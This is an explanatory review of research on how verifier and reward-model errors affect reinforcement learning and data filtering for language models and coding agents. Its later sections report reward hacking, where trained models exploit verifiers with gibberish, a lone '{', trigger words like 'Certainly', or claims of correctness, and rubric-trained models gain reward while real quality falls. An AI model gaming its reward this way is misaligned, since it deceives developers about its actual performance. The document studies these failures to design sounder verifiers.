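The 13.5-point gap overstates the effect on a typical case, because Ye and colleagues chose cases where the labels differed. The gap on all 887 cases is smaller, but that comparison is biased toward the model trained on the new labels, because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. On related medical tests, that model's advantage was about 1 point.

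The paper's 95% confidence interval for the gap on the physicians' cases is 10.6 to 16.6 points, but it seems to cover only the variation between checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). With only 50 cases, a gap of 13.5 points is about 7 cases, and a different set of 50 could easily give a gap outside that interval.

Only the labels differed between the two runs. The better labels came from a newer model with tools rather than from people, and the physicians only checked whether the new labels were better.

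### Flipping rewards at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems from MBPP. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and with a set probability the researchers reversed every test result for all 16.

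Late in training, models trained with the results reversed in up to 20% of groups scored within 1 point of models trained on correct results, and at 30% they were 2 points behind. The best scores during training were 8 points lower with 40% reversed and 30 points lower with 50% reversed. Small differences in these results mean little, since the best scores dropped more at 5% than at 20%, and the late-training drop in score at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points.

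The reason for this tolerance is simple. GRPO rewards each program relative to the group average, so reversing a whole group turns every push into an equal push in the opposite direction. If this happens with probability e, the average push is (1 − 2e) times the correct one, which is still 60% of its full strength at e = 0.2. (This ignores a fixed penalty for programs in the wrong format, which the researchers never reversed. It is probably why the model improved from 49 to 60 points even when half of the groups were reversed and the test results carried no information.)

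Errors that hit individual programs did more damage. The table shows the best scores out of 100 when 10% of results were wrong.

| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All tests for all 16 programs | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test for all 16 programs | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests for a single program | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| A single test for a single program | 85.4 | 87.5 |

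Individual errors were worse for both models, although most of these scores come from only one or two training runs. One likely reason is that individual errors still affect training once a model solves a problem every time. If all 16 programs are correct, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, even if all of the results are reversed. But if each program has a 10% chance of a reversed result, there is an 81% chance that at least one correct program is marked as a failure. When exactly one is, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations below the group average, so GRPO strongly discourages it. These updates cancel out on average, but they make training less stable.

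Real verifiers judge each attempt separately, so the individual errors are the more realistic test. The main result, that training tolerates 20% or even 30% errors, comes from runs with the milder kind of error.

### Whether more attempts can make up for errors

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed the rewards of individual attempts and tested whether extra computing power made up for the errors. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, with false positive and false negative rates between 0% and 50% and with 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. They ran each combination once.

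In these experiments, more attempts per problem helped at every error rate but did not close the gap to training with correct rewards. In a further set of runs, the larger model did better when trained with 64 attempts per problem and 30% errors of both kinds than with 4 attempts and no errors. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a bad verifier, but here it took up to 16 times as many, and a developer who could run that many would still do better with correct rewards.

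These results don't contradict Rad and colleagues' equation, in which random errors only slow learning, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a small KL penalty and stopped after one pass through the data. But they report that training rewards had leveled off well before the pass ended, as one would expect if the penalty was limiting the models' learning.

### Whether false negatives do more harm

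Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives. They base this on a formula fitted to the final accuracy of the larger model, where a is the false positive rate, b the false negative rate and r the number of attempts:

accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.565a − 0.936a² + 0.577b − 1.052b² − 1.978ab + 0.0344 · log₂ r

The formula gives the highest accuracy, 8.5 points above a perfect verifier, when about 30% of failures earn a reward (a = 0.30) and no successes lose theirs. It gives a similar peak, 7.9 points above a perfect verifier, when 27% of successes lose their reward (b = 0.27) and no failures earn one. Because the formula treats the two kinds of error almost identically, it doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that some false positives help while false negatives only hurt. Both peaks are probably side effects of fitting a simple curve to accuracy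 that stays fairly level and then drops sharply.

The order is reversed for the smaller model, where the fitted formula for final accuracy predicts a loss of 14 points from 50% false positives alone and 10 points from 50% false negatives alone. For both models, the large losses occur when both error rates are high. This fits the theory, in which signal strength is 1 − a − b.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues in support of their conclusion, but Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that their experiments can't settle the question. They varied the two error rates separately by making one random decision per group for each kind of error. A false negative decision turns every success in the group into a failure, so all rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A false positive decision makes all rewards 1, with the same result.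 If both happen, the rewards are reversed. With rates of 30% and 10%, the signal is correct in 63% of groups, reversed in 3% and missing in 34%, whichever kind of error has the higher rate.

So none of these experiments shows that one kind of random error is worse than another in reinforcement learning. The earlier argument against false positives was about filtering training data.

### Why the studies disagree

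Zhu and Kang's title calls noisy data destructive, while Plesner and colleagues' title calls an imperfect verifier good enough, but their measurements conflict less than these titles suggest. The table shows how many points performance fell with each kind of error, compared with training on correct labels or rewards.

| Share of errors | Wrong answers in the key (math) | Reversed groups (code) |
|---|---|---|
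| 10% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% | about 3–7 | 30 |
| 100% | 8–10 | not tested |

At 10%, the results are compatible, given the uncertainty in both. At 50%, the random errors that are supposed to be harmless do far more damage than the wrong answers, because the percentages measure different things. If half of the answer key is wrong, the other half still gives perfect rewards, but if every group has a 50% chance of reversal, none of the problems gives useful test results. Even an entirely wrong key correctly gives no reward to most wrong attempts, because they rarely match the key's wrong answer.

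Below an error rate of 50%, the effect of wrong labels depends mostly on whether the same errors repeat. In the programming experiment, the model saw each problem about 33 times, and the researchers decided anew each time whether to reverse the results. At a reversal rate of 20%, a problem gave correct results about 27 times and reversed ones about 7 times, so the correct results outweighed the reversed ones. By contrast, a wrong answer in an answer key gives the same wrong reward every time the problem comes up, so more training strengthens the error instead of averaging it out.

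Egashira and colleagues tested repeated errors by using verifiers that always gave the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. Depending on the property, training slowed, plateaued at a lower level, or collapsed. You can't tell from a verifier's overall error rate which of these will happen.

The size of a loss also depends on how much a model could have gained from correct rewards. In the programming experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 41 points, which left room for a large loss. Plesner and colleagues also trained on 250 graduate-level science questions, where reversing 30% of groups made no visible difference. But correct rewards had added only 6 points there, and each setting had one run, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest loss.

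A learned verifier's errors are more like those in a faulty answer key than random flips. The verifier usually gives similar verdicts on similar attempts, and it repeats its mistakes whenever the agent makes the same kind of attempt. Training can tolerate 20–30% random errors, but that is therefore not a safe target for a verifier trained on expert or AI labels.

### Rewards from real verifiers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the programming tests with language-model judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's rewards kept rising.

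Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the small one had lower precision. Its low precision may be partly a result of the failed training run as well as a cause, because the researchers measured each judge on the programs of the model it was training, and precision falls when a model writes fewer correct programs. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that precision matters more than catching every success.

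In the largest comparison of real verifiers, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a rubric, and the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the sum of all positive weights. Criteria for harmful content have negative weights. The researchers screened 52 language models as verifiers and selected 12 for training runs, though not every run finished.

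Verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were used both to measure each verifier's accuracy and to grade the trained models. The results therefore show how highly other language models rate a trained model, and those models may make the same mistakes as the verifier. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but a sample of 50 could contain none by chance even if 5% of Claude's verdicts were wrong.

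Averaged over the three fields, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap verifier, scored 1.0 point below the one trained with the best verifier in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude, partly because Claude judged one criterion at a time and Gemma up to three. However, the researchers chose Gemma after seeing how well models trained with it had done, and a developer has to choose before training. Under a rule of using the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy, the average gap from the best verifier was 2.7 points. On the full set of medical questions, the gap was 6.2 points, and the model achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

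"Best" here means the best of the verifiers they tried. They never trained a model with Claude Opus 4.6 or the other two graders, so nobody knows how much more a model would have learned from them. They didn't repeat runs under the same conditions, so a gap of a point or two may be chance.

Training with a weak verifier could make a model worse. The verifier LFM2 24B had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.54 on the harder medical questions. The smallest model trained with it, which had 1.7 billion parameters, ended up well below its starting score, though the 8-billion-parameter model still improved a little.

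Above that level, a verifier's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it worked in training. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on those questions. Gemma was one of the best verifiers for training, but when Qwen3 8B judged the answers of a copy of itself, the copy finished below its starting score. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a model is likely to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so training reinforces them.

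F1 also counts errors that have no effect on training. If a verifier wrongly decides that all eight answers to a question recommend seeing a doctor, F1 counts up to eight errors, but every reward rises by the same amount and GRPO then subtracts the increase. If the verifier misjudges one answer on the criterion with the largest weight, F1 counts only one error, but the best answer may get the lowest reward. A better test would measure how often a verifier ranks answers to the same question correctly, using the same weights as the reward.

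### Filtering the attempts that an agent imitates

For agents, the clearest evidence comes from experiments that use the verifier only to filter training data. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) compares two filters for command-line tasks. One kept trajectories that passed automatic tests, which a language model had written for each task, and the other kept trajectories that GPT-5.1 judged successful without running anything. At every training-set size tried, from 1,000 to 8,000 trajectories, the same 32-billion-parameter model did better on Terminal-Bench when trained on trajectories that had passed the tests.

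Only about 50,000 trajectories from a million tasks passed the tests. When so few attempts succeed, even a fairly good judge accepts more failures than successes, as the lenient verifier did in the section on theory. Wu, Li and colleagues don't report GPT-5.1's error rates, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The two methods may also have selected different kinds of tasks. Tests can only confirm results that a program can check, and Terminal-Bench also grades agents with tests.

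In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training Qwen3.5-27B on all of Qwen3.7-Max's attempts at new command-line tasks with training it on only the attempts that passed the tests. The easier tasks involved one software project, and the harder ones required the agent to change one project while using another as a reference.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
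| Teacher's success rate | 72.3% | 49.2% |
| Trajectories before and after filtering | 35,100 → 25,400 | 7,100 → 3,500 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, all attempts | 56.0% | 53.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, passed attempts only | 56.4% | 55.4% |

Filtering made almost no difference on the easier tasks, where about a quarter of the attempts had failed. On the harder tasks, where half had failed, it added 2.2 points even though it halved the training data. The scores are averages over six test runs that varied by 2 to 3 points, so this gain is uncertain. Filtering would probably have helped more if the filtered and unfiltered training sets had been the same size.

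The failed attempts still had some value. Even without filtering, training on the harder attempts raised the agent's score by 7 points from 46.2%. A strong teacher that fails a test may still have explored the project sensibly and done most of the work correctly. Reinforcement learning on a faulty answer key is different because it specifically rewards the wrong answers.

The source of the trajectories affected the agent's score more than filtering did. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained the agent on about 36,000 older trajectories from public collections, without filtering them, its average score over two test set-ups fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. Training on Qwen3.7-Max's new attempts at the same tasks in reconstructed environments, also without filtering, raised the score to 52.1%.

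The tests helped more when they also guided the work. In longer sessions, a simulated user asked for a series of changes and based its complaints on the test results. Without these results, the sessions became longer and less focused. Agents trained on sessions without test feedback passed 73.2% of the checks in a benchmark of multi-step coding sessions, compared with 76.9% for agents trained on sessions with it.

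## Why verifier accuracy and agent success come apart

Equally accurate verifiers can train agents of very different quality, as Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues found with two of their rubric verifiers. An agent's progress also depends on how far apart the verifier's scores are, which attempts the verifier misjudges, and whether it still judges well after training has changed the agent's behavior.

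### Correct rankings with almost equal scores

A reward model's accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. This can happen because training depends on how far apart the scores are, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

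Suppose a language model gives each of three answers a third of the time, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 puts C above B, so its accuracy is 67%. In the simplest form of training, the push toward an answer equals its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. For answer A, this is 1/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003 with reward model 1 and 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 with reward model 2. Counting all three answers, the true average reward at first rises 40 times as fast with the less accurate model. Training with reward model 2 also ends with the best answer, A, because the model still gives A the highest score.

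For best-of-N selection, the order is reversed. Reward model 1 always picks the best answer available, while reward model 2 picks C over B whenever A is unavailable. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

They call the missing quantity reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a reward and the mean reward over the answers the language model is likely to give. In the example, it is about 0.00007 for reward model 1 and 0.19 for reward model 2. According to their theorem, the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

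To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with six reward models, using a seventh, ArmoRM, to stand in for true human preferences. Five were ordinary reward models that correctly ranked 59–66% of the language model's own answer pairs and had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They made the sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training with this model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the ordinary models worked better than the true reward, though gains from such models level off sooner and can later reverse.

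After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 with a measure that averaged variance and accuracy. The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so it isn't a general rule.

The choice of algorithm also matters. These experiments used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. GRPO does both, so in a group containing A, B and C, reward model 1 would give the same normalized rewards as the true rewards do. But even with GRPO, a group in which every attempt gets the same score provides no training signal, so developers often drop prompts whose pass rate is too high or too low, as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes.

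Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, because it is measured over the answers that the language model is likely to give. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. High variance was not enough on its own. One of the four reward models had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it.

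### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training. It starts from the same rule, that the push toward an answer equals the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

Two kinds of verifier error are usually harmless. If a bad answer gets a reward that is wrong but still below the current average, training discourages the answer anyway. And wrong rewards for answers the language model almost never gives hardly affect its updates.

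The best-known harmful verifier error is giving a bad answer a high reward, because training then makes that answer more common. A middling reward for a bad answer can also do harm if the language model gives that answer more often than the best one. The model may then settle on the bad answer for a long time before it learns a better one.

A verifier error can help by keeping the language model from settling on a mediocre answer. In an example from the paper, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose the model gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is then −0.62, and training pushes the model toward the mediocre answer (0.2 × 1.42) about 18 times as strongly as toward the best one (0.01 × 1.62). Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average is close to 0.8 and the model has little incentive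 to look for the best one. If the verifier wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best answer gets a positive push.

This analysis covers a single prompt and a simplified model. If the mediocre and best answers have a lot in common, learning the mediocre one doesn't necessarily hinder learning the best one.

The same problem came up when Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When each instruction earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. Either reward tended to work when the two instructions were about equally easy at first. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Rubrics also give partial credit, so an agent can get stuck meeting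 only some of the criteria even when the verifier judges all of them correctly.

The researchers used their categories to build a new accuracy measure. It ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the average reward for the language model's own answers. They then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on a general benchmark was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

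### Good selection, failed training

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers for coding agents. Using verifier A to choose among an agent's attempts raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 points, and using verifier B raised it by 4.5 points. But when the verifiers provided rewards for reinforcement learning, training with A improved the agent steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

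The researchers explain the difference with two further measures. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

The other measure is expected calibration error, which compares scores with success rates. It groups attempts into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its success rate, weighted by the number of attempts in the bin. Suppose a verifier gives 60 attempts a score of 0.9 and 40 attempts a score of 0.2. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second succeeded, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. A's calibration error was a third of B's.

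A made-up case shows how selection can hide poor discrimination. Six attempts at one task include three successes:

| | Scores of the successes | Scores of the failures | Selected attempt | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | a success | 1 |
| Second verifier | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | a success | 0.33 |

Both verifiers work equally well for selection, which uses only the highest score. Training uses all six scores. Both verifiers give an average score of 0.5, but the second gives successes an average of 0.4 and failures an average of 0.6, so training with it would make failure more likely.

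Poor calibration is a less convincing explanation for the collapse. Shum and colleagues trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also subtracts the group average. If all of a verifier's scores were too low by 0.3, it would be poorly calibrated, but the subtraction would cancel the error. Their results also suggest that calibration can change without much effect on ranking. When they trained verifiers on one success for every eight failures instead of two successes for every failure, the calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349, but AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778 and the success rate after selection from 62.0% to 60.2%. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of rewards for robots, also notes that a reward can be useful without being calibrated. Verifier B was worse on both calibration and ranking, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

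Shum and colleagues computed AUC over attempts at all tasks together, so a verifier that recognizes easy tasks can score well without being able to tell apart two attempts at the same task. This may be why the older SWE-Gym verifier had almost the same AUC as their finished verifier on one agent's attempts (0.776 and 0.783) but did not help choose among them. The agent solved 51.6% of tasks in single attempts, 51.2% when the older verifier chose among 32 attempts, and 62.0% when the new one did.

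The researchers trained their finished verifier, SWE-RM, on attempts they had labeled by running tests. As they added labels, its ability to select successful attempts stopped improving much at about 25,000 examples, but the gap between its scores for successes and failures kept growing up to 100,000. A developer who tested only selection would have stopped collecting labels too early for a verifier used to train agents.

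Shum and colleagues then trained an agent with four kinds of reward. The table gives its success rates on three benchmarks other than the main one.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| A verifier with similar selection but lower AUC and worse calibration | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

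On SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark, the agent trained with the combined reward scored 54.8%, and the agent trained with tests alone scored 51.8%. The combined reward gives one point for passing the tests and adds SWE-RM's score, which is between 0 and 1. A failing attempt therefore never gets a higher reward than a passing one, so SWE-RM's mistakes only affect the order among attempts with the same test result. SWE-RM's score also gives the agent something to learn from when all attempts pass or all fail.

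### A better agent makes subtler mistakes

A verifier's accuracy also depends on whose work it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning and then judge one another's solutions. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, the judges caught errors less often and recognized correct solutions only slightly more often.

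Verification therefore helps weaker models more. When the researchers kept only the solutions a verifier accepted, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.5%. As a verifier, GPT-4o sometimes added hardly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. This happened when a strong model had written the solutions and the problems were either very easy or very hard.

A fixed verifier can become less accurate as the agent trained with it improves, even if the agent never learns to deceive it, because the remaining failures are harder to recognize. An accuracy figure from the start of training then gradually goes out of date.

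### When training finds the verifier's weak spots

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that compare a model's answer to a math problem with the known correct answer. When rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the format was unfamiliar. After training with the rules alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0 on six math benchmarks, compared with 57.3 when a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected.

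They then fine-tuned the small model as a verifier. Its precision on the rejected answers rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%. It was the better verifier by every static measure, but the best score from training with it was only 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the reward surged while the answers got worse, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

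This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward by exploiting an error in the verifier rather than by improving the work. The static test didn't reveal the error because its answers came from ordinary models, which hardly ever answer a math problem with a bracket. More accurate labels for those answers wouldn't have helped. A verifier's training data would have to include the strange answers themselves, labeled as wrong.

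Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of deliberately deceptive answers. Fine-tuning made their verifier more vulnerable to answers that opened with a claim to be correct, which fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22%. But the test did not fully predict which weaknesses agents would exploit in training. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of gibberish from 21% to 11%, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks that emerged in training. The original small model was also easy to fool, but Qwen2.5-7B never exploited it in training, perhaps because it wasn't strong enough to find the verifier's weak spots.

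The most robust verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. Answers that opened with a claim to be correct fooled it 0.2% of the time, and a training run with it showed no hacking. Another verifier, which writes out its reasoning, was slightly more accurate on the static test, but such answers fooled it 22% of the time. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that answer directly, because written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunities to mislead the verifier. But the two verifiers differ in other ways too, and in the SWE-World experiments the verifier trained without reasoning was the one that the agent exploited.

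An agent can learn to exploit a verifier's error only if it happens to trigger that error during training. Gupta and Joshi report that a false positive triggered by the word "python" drove one model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another, triggered by the opening "Certainly", left it stuck at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Chance also plays a part, so one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. In an experiment by Li that Gupta and Joshi summarize, five of ten training runs with the same kind of judge collapsed, and 88% of the judge's false positives were empty answers.

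### Weak and strong rubric verifiers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier to decide which rubric criteria an answer met. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76–82% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

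Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, medicine | peaked at 0.293, then fell | still rising at 0.316 |

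Between steps 200 and 450, the model trained with the weak verifier lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, even though the training reward kept rising.

The starting levels in the table probably overstate deliberate-looking exploitation, because a verdict that flips by chance between two checkpoints also counts as a new credit. The rise under the weak verifier is better evidence, because it means that a growing share of what the model was learning improved its score only under that verifier.

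Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point the criterion required. These errors are systematic, and an agent can trigger them without writing anything strange.

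A stronger verifier also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's answers from before and after medical training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right.

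The step labels behind Scout, which count some destructive actions as correct, have the same kind of gap.

### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts. Most have one good answer and three worse ones, and a reward model has to score the good answer highest.

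RewardBench 2 scores predict well how reward models perform at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. But the reward models ranged from poor to very good, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't mean the benchmark can show which of two top reward models is better.

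For reinforcement learning, benchmark scores are mostly useful for identifying reward models that are too poor to use. In one experiment, researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1, using 17 different reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar averages of around 60. The results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. In those cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores brought little or no improvement.

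Even closely related models can be mismatched, such as a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and a language model built on Llama 3.1's base version. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. But shared lineage doesn't always help. In the rubric experiments by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model got worse when an untrained copy of itself was the verifier.

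The result for reinforcement learning may also look more uniform than it was, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model, which would hide any later collapse. *R-Align* (2026) examined whole training runs with two reward models of similar benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but one language model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

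Scores on other benchmarks are less predictive of downstream results. Reward models' scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether they can follow individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement-learning results. Scores on the two older benchmarks in the comparison had correlations below 0.15. These figures appear to rest on only six reward models, so they are very uncertain.

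Accuracy does predict training results in some settings. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well simulated robots learned from it. The study measured accuracy by the distance between predicted and true rewards, not just their order, on held-out trajectories from the robots' own tasks. Both choices avoid problems that weaken general ranking benchmarks.

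### What to measure for each use

Selection is the easiest use of a verifier to test. Developers collect several attempts per task from their own agent, have the verifier choose one, and compare the success rate with that of single attempts and with that of the best possible choice. The test should use as many attempts per task as the finished system will. In experiments by Shum and colleagues, verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts grew, because each additional failed attempt is another chance for the verifier to give a high score by mistake. A general benchmark is good enough for drawing up a shortlist of verifiers to test this way.

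When the verifier filters training data, the most useful metric is precision at the chosen cut-off. The selection formula in the theory section links this precision to the agent's success rate. Developers should measure precision on the agent's own attempts, separately for easy and hard tasks, and repeat the measurement for each new agent. Calibration matters more for filtering than for group-based training, because a cut-off of 0.9 is only meaningful if about 90% of attempts with that score succeed.

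No single measurement reliably predicts how well a verifier will work as a reward. The most informative one before training is probably how well the verifier separates successes from failures among the agent's attempts at the same task, including how far apart it scores them. The test should also include deceptive and empty attempts. But the reward hacking that Huang and colleagues observed began only after about 450 steps, so a test at the start or a short trial run would have missed it.

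Developers therefore need to keep checking the verifier during training. *VeriCUA* (2026) did this for agents that operate computers by comparing every verdict with the result of an executable check. The trained verifier wrongly rejected 4.6% of successful attempts, compared with 10.0% for an untrained version. It also agreed with the checks more often overall than the untrained version did, by 4.2 points in the first half of the agent's training and 3.2 points in the second.

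Where no such check exists, the comparison needs fresh gold labels. At OSReward's pace, labeling 100 attempts at each of five checkpoints would take about 390 hours. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign for rubric-based training that takes less work. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak verifier's reward never indicated when to stop.
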